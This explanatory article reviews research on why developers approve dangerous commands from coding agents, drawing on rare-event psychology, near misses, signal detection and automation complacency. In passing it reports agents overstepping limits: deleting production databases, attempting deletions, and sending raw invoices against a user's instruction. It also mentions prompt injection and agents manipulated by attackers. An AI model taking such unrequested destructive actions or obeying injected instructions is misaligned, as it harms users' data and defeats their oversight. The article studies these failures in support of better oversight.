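As with a developer's sessions, most samples of size *k* miss an event of probability *p* when *k* × *p* is below about 0.7. A 5% event, for example, is missing from most samples of 13 or fewer. In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev describes the result as people behaving as if they believe that "it won't happen to me."

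| Outcomes recalled (*k*) | Chance of missing a 10% loss | Chance of missing a 5% loss | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 95% |

The developer with one catastrophe in 1,000 lightly supervised sessions recalls ten of those sessions at random before each new one. There is a 99% chance that all ten went well, in which case light supervision appears to save 2 minutes with no downside. There is a 1% chance that the ten include the catastrophe, in which case light supervision appears to lose an average of 50 hours a session and careful supervision looks far better. The developer is therefore careful in only about one session in 100, even though the full record strongly favours careful supervision. To have an even chance of recalling the catastrophe, they would have to recall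 about 693 sessions every time.

Other rules can produce similar behaviour. Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, fitted Barron and Erev's data surprisingly well with a rule that picks the option more likely to give the better outcome. A developer following that rule would also choose light supervision, which gives the better outcome in 9,999 sessions out of 10,000.

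The three-step model is also too simple. Erev and colleagues ran a competition to predict the results of a new experiment. Of the 25 models entered, the top 12 were all variants of the organizers' own model, which combines small samples with an estimate of each option's true average. A developer with some sense of the overall average would be careful in more than one session in 100.

### Overestimating a loss and still taking the risk

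Barron and Yechiam (2009) found that people could overestimate the probability of a rare loss and still keep risking it. Their participants chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which have the same average. Most choices were for the gamble, yet participants estimated the chance of the 20-point loss at about 25% on average. At that probability the gamble would lose 5 points on average, so they seemed to prefer the option that was worse by their own estimates.

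Barron and Ursino found the same thing with 24 students who all saw an identical sequence of 100 rounds, 15 of them losses. In the second half, the students put the chance of a loss at 27% on average, although losses had occurred in about 16% of the rounds so far. They took the gamble 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 overestimated the chance of a loss but chose as if they underweighted it. Barron and Ursino had no clear explanation for this.

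Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, offered one explanation. They repeated the task in three experiments with about 400 people and got the same averages, then looked at each person round by round. About three-quarters of the participants they classified gave estimates that rose and fell with the time since the last loss, as though losses followed a pattern, when in fact they were random. And 83% of participants were less likely to gamble in rounds where they gave a higher estimate. So their choices broadly matched their beliefs at the time, though those beliefs were wrong.

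A made-up example shows how this produces the odd averages. Suppose a person puts the chance of a loss at 5% in seven rounds out of ten, and at 70% in the other three because they feel a loss is due. The gamble is worth taking whenever the chance of a loss is below 15%, so they gamble 70% of the time, even though their average estimate of 24.5% is well above the true chance.

At the end, the participants still recalled an average of about 15 of the 18 losses they had seen. Paying people for accurate estimates brought their estimates closer to 15%, but it also made them gamble more, clearly so in the largest experiment.

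A developer could easily fall into the same habit, approving each command because they don't expect *this* one to be the disaster, even if they think agents are dangerous in general. It makes sense to be more careful when there is evidence of greater risk. For example, a command that changes a live database deserves more attention than one that reformats a file. But varying caution is a mistake when the developer bases it on a pattern that isn't there.

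### Do people remember disasters better?

The small-samples model assumes that every outcome is equally easy to recall. This is hard to believe for a catastrophe, because few people who had lost a production database would remember it as one session among a thousand.

Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and Marcia Spetch have studied this objection for over a decade. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (2011), Ludvig and Spetch used gambles with two equally likely outcomes, so that neither was rare. People who learned the odds from experience took more risks with gains than with losses, the reverse of the usual pattern when people read the odds. In *Remembering the best and worst of times* (2013), Madan, Ludvig and Spetch proposed that people remember the largest gains and losses best and so give them too much weight.

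This bias can be useful. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue that someone with time to consider only a few possible outcomes should over-represent the most important ones, even if others are more probable. They contrast a traumatic car accident, which comes to mind easily, with the 2,476th safe drive home.

The figure of one careful session in 100 depends heavily on the assumption that developers recall sessions at random. If the catastrophe were ten times as likely to come to mind as any ordinary session, a developer recalling ten sessions would think of it 9% of the time. If it were 100 times as likely, they would think of it 61% of the time and usually supervise carefully.

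*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) is the closest experimental test. In it, 250 students chose repeatedly between pictures of doors and saw the results for both the door they opened and the one they left closed. For one group, the rare outcomes were also the most extreme in the game. These students could accept a sure loss of 4 points or a 10% chance of losing 40. For the other group, the rare outcome was an unremarkable zero. For example, they could take 36 points for sure or a gamble with a 90% chance of 40 points and a 10% chance of nothing.

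The extreme loss made students more cautious, but they still usually took the gamble. In the second half of the experiment, they took it in 91% of choices when the rare bad outcome was a zero and in 79% when it was the 40-point loss. The small-samples model fitted best with samples of only three outcomes, and giving extreme outcomes a slightly higher chance of entering the sample improved the fit further.

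A 40-point loss in a game is a weak stand-in for the loss of a company's database, which could be far more memorable. Researchers also disagree about what makes an outcome extreme. Holwerda and Newell explain in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?* that it may have to be the best or worst a person has experienced, or it may only have to be far from the middle.

Newer work suggests that the order of experience also matters. In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026) gave some students better odds early and worse odds later, and gave others the reverse. By the end, when everyone had the same odds, the groups chose alike. The range of payoffs had a more lasting effect. Introducing an option with unusually high and low payoffs at the start changed how students chose between the other options, but introducing it later made no difference.

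If this carries over to coding agents, a lucky first month should not permanently set a developer's estimate of the failure rate, but the worst outcome they see early on may affect what they later treat as serious. The comparison is distant, since every outcome in these experiments had a probability of at least 20%.

Better memory for extremes also helps only people who have something extreme to remember, and most developers in the worked example do not.

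### Losses much rarer than 5%

Losses in laboratory experiments are far more common than the ones developers face. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, note that the vast majority of "rare" events in these experiments have a probability between 5% and 20%, and that the lowest they had found was about 1 in 200. Much rarer losses are impractical to test because most participants would never see one. If a loss had a 1 in 10,000 chance on each press of a button, about 96% of people who pressed it 400 times would never see the loss.

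Perfors and Van Dam avoided the problem by telling people the odds. They recruited 519 people online and gave each between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand. Participants then chose between two gambles. The riskier one offered larger gains but had a very small chance of losing everything. The safer gamble had no chance of a loss in one version of the choice and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything in the other, about a fifteenth of the riskier gamble's chance.

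When the safer gamble carried no risk, a slight majority preferred it (about 56%, judging by the reported test statistic). When it carried the 1 in 10,000 risk, about 69% chose the riskier gamble. People seemed to distinguish no risk from some risk, but to treat two tiny risks as about the same even though one was fifteen times the other. The number of points they could lose also made little difference.

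Participants also chose a plan for 2,000 plays. Over that many plays, a risk of 15 in 10,000 per play gives a 95% chance of losing everything at least once, compared with 18% for a risk of 1 in 10,000. In simulations, always taking the riskier gamble left players about 3,000 points worse off. Even so, when both gambles carried a risk, a small majority of those who picked one gamble for all 2,000 plays picked the riskier one.

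Developers, too, are usually choosing between two small risks. If they treat both as "tiny", they will choose based on the minutes saved. Perfors and Van Dam's experiment shows that stating the odds may not be enough to make people distinguish between very small risks. But its participants read the odds, and most stood to lose less than a dollar, so it cannot show how much weight a developer would give to a 1 in 10,000 catastrophe after living through one.

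## How people act after a disaster or a near miss

In a laboratory game where each round carries about a 1 in 100 chance of a loss, most people who play a few hundred rounds will have at least one. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) pooled seven experiments with this kind of game to find out what people did after a loss.

### Disasters in a simulated village

The game shows a map of three villages, and in each round the player chooses a house to live in. A house in the safe village earns the player about 10 points a round. A house in either of the two risky villages earns about 15, but each round it has a 0.9% chance of being hit by a disaster, which loses the player hundreds of points. In one risky village, a disaster strikes about once in 100 rounds and hits 90% of the houses. In the other, one strikes about once in 10 rounds and hits 9%, so the player's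 own risk is the same in both. A table on the screen shows the odds throughout the game.

The players were 841 undergraduates in Australia and Britain, who made 400 choices each and earned a small bonus for their points. For half the game, a disaster took away about 541 points, so all three villages gave almost the same number of points on average. For the other half, it took away about 819, which made the risky villages 25% worse than the safe one. Players still chose a risky village in 48% of those rounds.

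Disasters hit the houses of 681 players a total of 1,611 times. In the round after their house was first hit, 70% of these players moved, although each move took a few points off their score. A round later, only 25% moved.

Most of these moves did not make the player safer. Judging by the percentages Liang and colleagues report, only about 27% of the players went to the safe village after their first disaster. Roughly 290 others paid to move to a house with the same risk as the one they had left.

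Players were also more likely to leave the village after a large disaster (52%) than after a small one (28%), even though their own loss and future risk were the same. A developer's lost database is more like the small disaster, because other developers' databases usually survive.

Players also saw disasters that missed them. Liang and colleagues compared the share of people who moved house just before and just after each kind of event:

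| What the disaster hit | Rise in moves, village with rare large disasters | Rise in moves, village with frequent small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own house | 53 points | 45 points |
| Other houses in the player's village | 14 points | 8 points |
| Another village | About 0 | About 0 |

Near misses made people a little more careful, and distant disasters had no detectable effect. The figures include every move, even one next door, so they overstate how many people went somewhere safer. None of these events gave players new information about the odds, which they could read on the screen. The direct hit differed from the others in that players lost points.

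Some players kept taking the risk. Disasters hit 261 players (31%) at least three times. In this group, 18% went to the safe village after the first disaster, 18% after the second and 21% after the last. Those who went there after the first must have left again, because they had more disasters later. Liang and colleagues describe these players as habitual risk-takers, because people with more disasters also made more risky choices over the whole game (a correlation of 0.52).

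The game's design produces part of that correlation. Someone who never leaves the risky villages can expect 3.6 disasters in 400 rounds, while someone who leaves for good after the first disaster cannot have a second. The group of 261 therefore excludes everyone who learned to stay away. Staying in a risky village was also not a mistake during the half of the game in which all three villages paid the same.

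### The wavy recency effect

In some experiments, people's caution after a loss rises and falls, rather than peaking right away and gradually fading as one might expect. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev named this pattern the wavy recency effect in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015).

*Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) illustrates the effect with data from 128 people. Each person chose 100 times between a certain payoff of zero and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome, and saw what both options paid. People responded least to the rare outcome three rounds after it occurred and most 11 to 16 rounds after. So when the rare outcome was a loss, they were most willing to gamble shortly after it and most cautious about a dozen rounds later.

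The proposed explanation is that people look for patterns. Before each choice, they recall earlier moments that followed a similar run of outcomes and pick whatever worked best then. People already rely on small samples, and the sample is even smaller just after a disaster because fewer earlier moments resemble the present one. Suppose a gamble pays 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise loses 10, for an average loss of 0.1 points. In round 64, a player whose last three rounds all went well has about 44 similar moments to recall. Over those moments combined, the gamble comes out ahead just under half the time. A player who saw a loss in the last three rounds has fewer than five similar moments. These often include no further loss, so the gamble comes out ahead about 60% of the time.

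According to *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), rare losses trigger the wavy recency effect when people learn the results of both options, but not when they learn only the result of their own choice. A developer who reacts to a loss by reading every permission prompt is closer to the first case.

A rare event may affect people's beliefs and choices differently. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) found that after a recent rare event, people gave lower estimates of the chance of another but chose as if another had become more likely. Results for rare wins also conflict. *On the nature of recency after rare event in decisions from experience* notes that some studies found people repeating the choice that had just won, while others found them avoiding it. The "11 to 16 rounds" may not correspond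 to 11 to 16 coding sessions, because the rounds in these games are nearly identical and follow one another quickly, whereas sessions with an agent differ and may be days apart.

### Flood insurance after a flood

Over longer periods, caution seems to wear off. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) found that the number of US households with flood insurance jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to its earlier level.

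The risk of a flood does not fall just because the last one was some years ago. Gallagher found that the pattern best fitted people who learn from floods but forget old ones, or never knew about them. Communities that had escaped the flood but shared a television market with the victims also bought more insurance, though the increase was only about a third as large as in the flooded communities. Real disasters elsewhere therefore had some effect, unlike the distant disasters in the village game.

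People have to keep paying for flood insurance, and in most years they get nothing back. Careful supervision is similar, because a developer who resolves after a loss to read every command has to renew that decision in every session, and the effort usually brings no benefit.

### When a bad outcome ends the learning

Some people instead become too cautious because of the hot-stove effect, in which a bad result makes them avoid an option for good. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) offers this effect as another explanation for why people and organizations seem averse to risk. They may have stopped collecting evidence about the options that once hurt them, without having any particular dislike of risk.

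A made-up example shows how the bias arises. Each lightly supervised session has a 90% chance of saving a developer 2 minutes and a 10% chance of a failure that loses 10, so light supervision saves 0.8 minutes per session on average. Developers go back to careful supervision for good once their own running total is no longer positive. The 41% of developers who have a failure in the first five sessions all give up light supervision. They then have no further lightly supervised sessions to correct their impression that it loses time.

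The opposite mistake corrects itself. If each failure wasted 20 minutes, light supervision would lose time on average. A developer with a lucky start would continue with it, but the failures would eventually waste more time than light supervision had saved.

Catastrophes are so rare that this correction can take years. At 1,000 sessions a year and a risk of 1 in 10,000, an overconfident developer waits ten years on average for a catastrophe to correct them. Exaggerated fear can last even longer. A developer whose catastrophe comes in session 100 has seen a rate of 1 in 100, and would need another 9,900 clean sessions to bring it down to the true rate, which won't happen if they have stopped using agents.

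The bias can also appear when people choose an option less often after a bad result, without stopping completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to these people, who collect less evidence about the option. People who keep choosing the option can recover. The experiment in *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* found that people stayed averse to risk after early losses, but less so as they gained new experience.

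A frightened developer who keeps using the agent but reads its prompts still learns what it would have done, while one who gives up agents learns nothing more about them. In the earlier worked example, where light supervision loses more time than it saves, exaggerated fear happens to lead to the right choice. But it leads to the wrong choice when a developer who once lost a database won't let an agent work unattended even on a disposable copy.

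### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. People could use it to learn about a risk without being harmed, but they often take it as a sign of safety.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that people judged the manager of a spacecraft project that had escaped failure by luck much as they judged the manager of one that had succeeded without a near miss. People who knew of earlier near misses also made riskier choices than people who did not. Their probability of failure was no lower, but it seemed to worry them less.

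In the village game, near misses made people slightly more careful. This may differ from the spacecraft result because players saw blackened houses all around their own, which made it obvious that the disaster had almost reached them, while a lucky spacecraft mission looks like a mission that worked. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin tested this distinction in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). People took more risk after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened.

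### Normalization of deviance

Repeated near misses can change what an organization regards as safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing all seven crew members.

The cause was a failed O-ring, one of the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and let the next shuttle fly. When that shuttle came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Over several years they came to accept damage that the original design had not allowed for, without any single decision to lower the standard.

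Schneier (2016), in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, applied the idea to computer security, where people deliberately ignore procedures because they believe they know better. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied it to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red. Rehberger argues that companies let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions, find that this usually goes well, and then relax or drop human oversight. They mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, but he expects relaxed oversight to let ordinary mistakes through too.

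The programmer Simon Willison admitted in his review of the year, *2025* (Willison, 2025), that he runs agents without permission prompts all the time, though he knows the risks. "It hasn't burned me yet", he wrote, and called that the problem. By May 2026 he no longer reviewed every line that agents wrote, even for production software. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, he warned that each unmonitored success raises the risk that he will trust an agent at the wrong moment (Willison, 2026).

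He also defends the habit by comparing it to how engineers at large companies routinely use other teams' services without reading the code unless something breaks. He is uneasy with the comparison because agents, unlike teams, have no reputation to protect.

Willison's forecasts show how hard it is to argue from a disaster that has not happened. In January 2026, he predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that coding-agent security would have a Challenger disaster within a year. He added that every six months he predicts a headline-making prompt injection attack, and it never happens. The losses at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS followed within four months, but neither account involves an attacker.

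The Challenger comparison has two weaknesses. People study the shuttle programme because it ended in disaster, while organizations that relaxed a rule without harm attract no such attention, even though the old rule was sometimes too strict. NASA's engineers also had physical evidence of trouble in the damaged seals, whereas a developer with 500 clean sessions may have seen no warning. The comparison fits better when an agent has already overstepped several times and the developer has come to see this as normal.

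### A near deletion and a real one

An agent might try to delete a production database and fail only because a password had expired. The research suggests that the developer will then become slightly more careful if the danger was obvious, and possibly less careful if the session otherwise went well. A developer who auto-approves the agent's actions may never notice the attempt.

A near miss deserves more weight than people give it. Suppose a developer believes that an agent attempts such a deletion in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, and that luck prevents the harm nine times in ten. The catastrophe rate is then 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the developer holds the first belief about as firmly as if it came from 1,000 earlier sessions. After 300 sessions without an attempt, they should lower their estimate of the catastrophe rate to 1 in 13,000. After 300 sessions with one attempt, they should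 raise it to 1 in 6,500, whether or not the attempt succeeded, because the difference is only luck. In the village game, however, a direct hit affected people roughly four to six times as much as a near miss.

The calculation changes if a safeguard stopped the deletion, because the same safeguard may stop the next one. A database that blocks deletion commands probably will, but a developer who happened to be reading closely that evening is less dependable.

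A developer who has lost data will probably react strongly at first, but the reaction may not make them safer. Switching to a rival agent with the same access to the same database leaves them exposed, like moving to another house in a risky village. Reading every command lowers the risk, but they may stop after many harmless sessions, much as households let flood insurance lapse.

Grigorev's changes after the DataTalks.Club loss included taking Terraform away from the agent and reviewing each plan himself. The first lowers his risk even when he is inattentive, but the second protects him only while he keeps reading the plans closely.

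## Why dangerous requests are approved

A developer may approve a dangerous command because they accept the risk or because they don't notice it. Willison runs agents without permission prompts although he knows what could happen. Grigorev saw the `terraform destroy` command and let it run, but he hadn't noticed the overwritten state file that made it dangerous.

Underweighting can explain why people accept a risk they know about. Research on attention is more useful for explaining why they overlook one, since nobody can weigh a danger they haven't noticed.

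### One dangerous prompt in a session

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

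Only 143 testers refused (13.6%). Early in a session they refused about 17% of the time, and after 50 or more prompts about 5%.

These figures may mix the two failures, because Anthropic did not report whether the testers who approved had seen anything wrong. The testers were working in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose. Some may have read the command and approved it because they thought it couldn't hurt anyone there, but might refuse it on a real project. They also knew they were being watched, which could have made them more careful. So the refusal rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

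### Rare targets are often missed

Psychologists have studied missed dangers mostly with images, such as X-rays of luggage. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005) tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found it with baggage images, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

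Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 together, so that half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in the later review.

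Searchers can miss a target even more often when it is extremely rare. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice recognizing the rarest items, so expectation may not be the only cause.

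Mitroff points out that cancer turns up in perhaps 1 mammogram in 100, but any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. Dangerous commands may be similar. A developer might see some kind of risky command every month, but see an archive that overwrites a state file only once in a career.

### How rarity moves the threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well people can recognize a target from how readily they report one. Suppose each request gives a developer an impression of danger, *x*, which averages 0 for harmless requests and a higher value, *d′*, for dangerous ones. In both cases *x* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so some harmless requests look worse than some dangerous ones. The developer refuses a request when *x* is above a threshold. A larger *d′* makes the two kinds easier to tell apart. With a higher threshold, the developer refuses fewer harmless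 requests but approves more dangerous ones.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* illustrates this with results from 141 people. When half the images had a target, people found 58% of the targets and reported a target in 2% of the images without one. When 10% had a target, they found only 40% of the targets, but their false alarms also fell, to 0.4%. These averages give a *d′* of about 2.3 and 2.4, respectively, while the threshold for reporting a target rose from 2.05 to 2.65. People could recognize the target about equally well in both cases, but they required stronger evidence before reporting it when targets were rare.

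Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern when they combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the threshold by about 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on *d′*. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. In most of the comparisons, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, far more often than catastrophic commands do.

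A higher threshold can be sensible. Let *q* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *F* the cost of stopping a harmless request and *M* the cost of approving a dangerous one. Refusing has the lower expected cost when *x* is more than β times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a harmless one, where

β = ((1 − *q*) / *q*) × (*F* / *M*)

With two normal distributions, that ratio of likelihoods is e raised to the power (*d′x* − *d′*²/2). Setting it equal to β and solving for *x* gives the best threshold:

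*x*\* = *d′*/2 + (ln β)/*d′*

Rarer danger raises β and so raises the threshold, while a more harmful mistake lowers it. In the earlier invented figures, a catastrophe loses 500 hours. If stopping to investigate a harmless command takes 2 minutes, then *M* is 15,000 times *F*. With one catastrophe in 10,000 sessions and 40 requests a session, 1 request in 400,000 is dangerous.

| Share of requests that are dangerous | *M*/*F* | *d′* | Best threshold | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests stopped |
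|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 2 | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 15,000 | 2 | −1.51 | 0.02% | 93% |
| 1 in 400,000 | 15,000 | 2 | 2.64 | 74% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 400,000 | 15,000 | 4 | 2.82 | 12% | 0.2% |

In the fourth row, a developer who uses the best possible threshold still approves 74% of dangerous requests. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but the time spent on false alarms would outweigh the benefit. A high approval rate for dangerous requests therefore doesn't prove carelessness. The last row shows how much it helps when danger is easier to recognize.

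Underweighting leads developers to approve even more dangerous requests, because people who expect less danger need stronger evidence to recognize it. If the developer in the fourth row acts as if danger were ten times rarer than it is, the threshold rises to 3.79 and they approve 96% of dangerous requests.

Feedback seems to strengthen the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the threshold when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In some related tasks, such as matching unfamiliar faces, the effect appeared only with feedback. Developers get something like this feedback when approved commands run without trouble, as nearly all of them do.

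### When attention drifts

The threshold account assumes that people look at every request with the same care. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with no feedback. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else.

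People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in several of the analyses their minds wandered more when targets were rare. Once Dewis and colleagues took mind wandering into account, the rarity of targets usually added little to their predictions. They still think rarity has some direct effect, partly because the models fitted almost equally well and partly because many earlier studies point that way. The experiment also did not control when people's minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

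A developer who has raised their threshold for rejecting commands will still stop one that looks bad enough, but a developer who isn't paying attention to the permission prompt may approve it.

Habit can have a similar effect. Caruso and colleagues mention that people who keep giving the same answer become primed to give it again before they have properly judged the case. A developer who has approved 50 requests in a row could easily approve the next one this way. A slip like this spoils one trial in a laboratory, but an approved deletion may be irreversible.

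### Habituation to security warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to something that recurs. Unlike the prevalence effect, it depends on how often people see the same sort of message, so it could occur even if many of the messages were about real dangers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that research on security dialogs has found that people pay less attention to them with repeated exposure. Based on their own study of software practitioners, they argue that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat them as a lasting preference.

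People can also respond to a new warning out of habit. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembles familiar boilerplate. Permission prompts in a coding agent nearly all look alike, whether the command lists files or deletes them.

Research on product labels has found something similar. Conzola (2003), in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, reviewed studies in which people who were more familiar with a product were less likely to notice, read or obey its warnings. Feeling familiar may not be enough, however, because in Conzola's own experiments advertisements made products seem more familiar without affecting how well people remembered the warnings.

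### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and does not go away with simple practice.

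Developers delegate tasks to a coding agent so they can do something else in the meantime, and they are often busy with that other work when the agent requests approval. If the agent has been right 999 times, the other work is usually a better use of the next minute than watching the agent. But the developer then comes to the thousandth request with little idea of what the agent has been doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects this with the "irony of automation", in which people find it harder to step in reliably as a system becomes more capable, especially in rare events.

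### Why refusals fell during a session

Anthropic's testers refused less often in longer sessions, which fits most of these explanations. They may have been tired or bored, or stopped reading prompts that all looked the same. They may also have learned to trust an agent that had not yet asked for anything dangerous.

What would get testers to refuse dangerous requests again should depend on why they stopped. A break would help tired testers, and a prompt with a new layout would help those who had become habituated. Neither should have much effect on testers who had come to trust the agent, though an obvious mistake by the agent might. Anthropic did not report testing any of these.

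It also did not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether they raised their threshold for refusing or became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate throughout, their *d′* fell from about 0.9 early on to 0.2 after 50 prompts, when they could barely tell the two kinds of command apart. If *d′* instead stayed at 0.9 and only the threshold rose, their refusals of harmless prompts must have dropped from 3% to about 0.5%.

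The drop may also be partly due to differences between the people in each group. People who approve everything without reading may get through more prompts. Anthropic does not state whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts.

The drop is the smaller part of the problem, whatever caused it. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had little time to get tired or learn that this agent was safe. They may have brought a habit of approving requests from other software, or not cared what happened in a test environment. Some may not have understood the command.

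### When dangerous requests are common

Two other experiments of 2026 made bad requests frequent, so rarity cannot explain why people approved them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action allowed 40% of these. Of this group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

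People seem to have approved these requests partly because they noticed the risk and accepted it. Every prompt described the action in plain language, and people most often allowed the actions that seemed least harmful. Few would consider an unrequested phone call to an airport a disaster. It is more worrying that 35% allowed a permanent deletion, though the timesheet being deleted was imaginary.

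*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests whose danger may not be visible in the approval prompt. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who reads the prompt carefully may still find nothing wrong.

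Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
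| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

*d′* rises from about 1.3 with the first kind of prompt to about 1.8 with the last. Volunteers also became more suspicious of safe requests, but most of the improvement came from better distinguishing dangerous requests from safe ones. Hossain and colleagues are less certain that spelling out the consequence helps than that adding information does. With 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

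People who used the short description, which is the closest to an ordinary permission prompt, approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though half of all requests were unsafe. Closer attention would not have helped much where the prompt left out the facts they needed.

### Checks that miss the problem

People can also work hard at supervision but check the wrong things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident in every task, although they found the defect much more often in some tasks than in others.

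Technical knowledge may help less than one would hope. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Few noticed anything wrong, and people with technical expertise did no better than the rest. Many were too absorbed in the task to pay attention to the agent's behaviour. Warnings that interrupted them helped, but most people still missed the attack. Spotting a deceptive agent is probably harder than spotting a destructive command, so the result applies only loosely to permission prompts.

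Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. A deleted database may leave no trace in the code, so even a thorough code review may not reveal it.

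## How developers' supervision changes as they use agents

Paid testers in an Anthropic experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Over months of ordinary work, many developers stop the agent from asking for permission.

### Auto-approval and interruptions

In February 2026 Anthropic published usage data for people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually with experience and passed 40% by 750 sessions.

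Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work in response to a message. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each action beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

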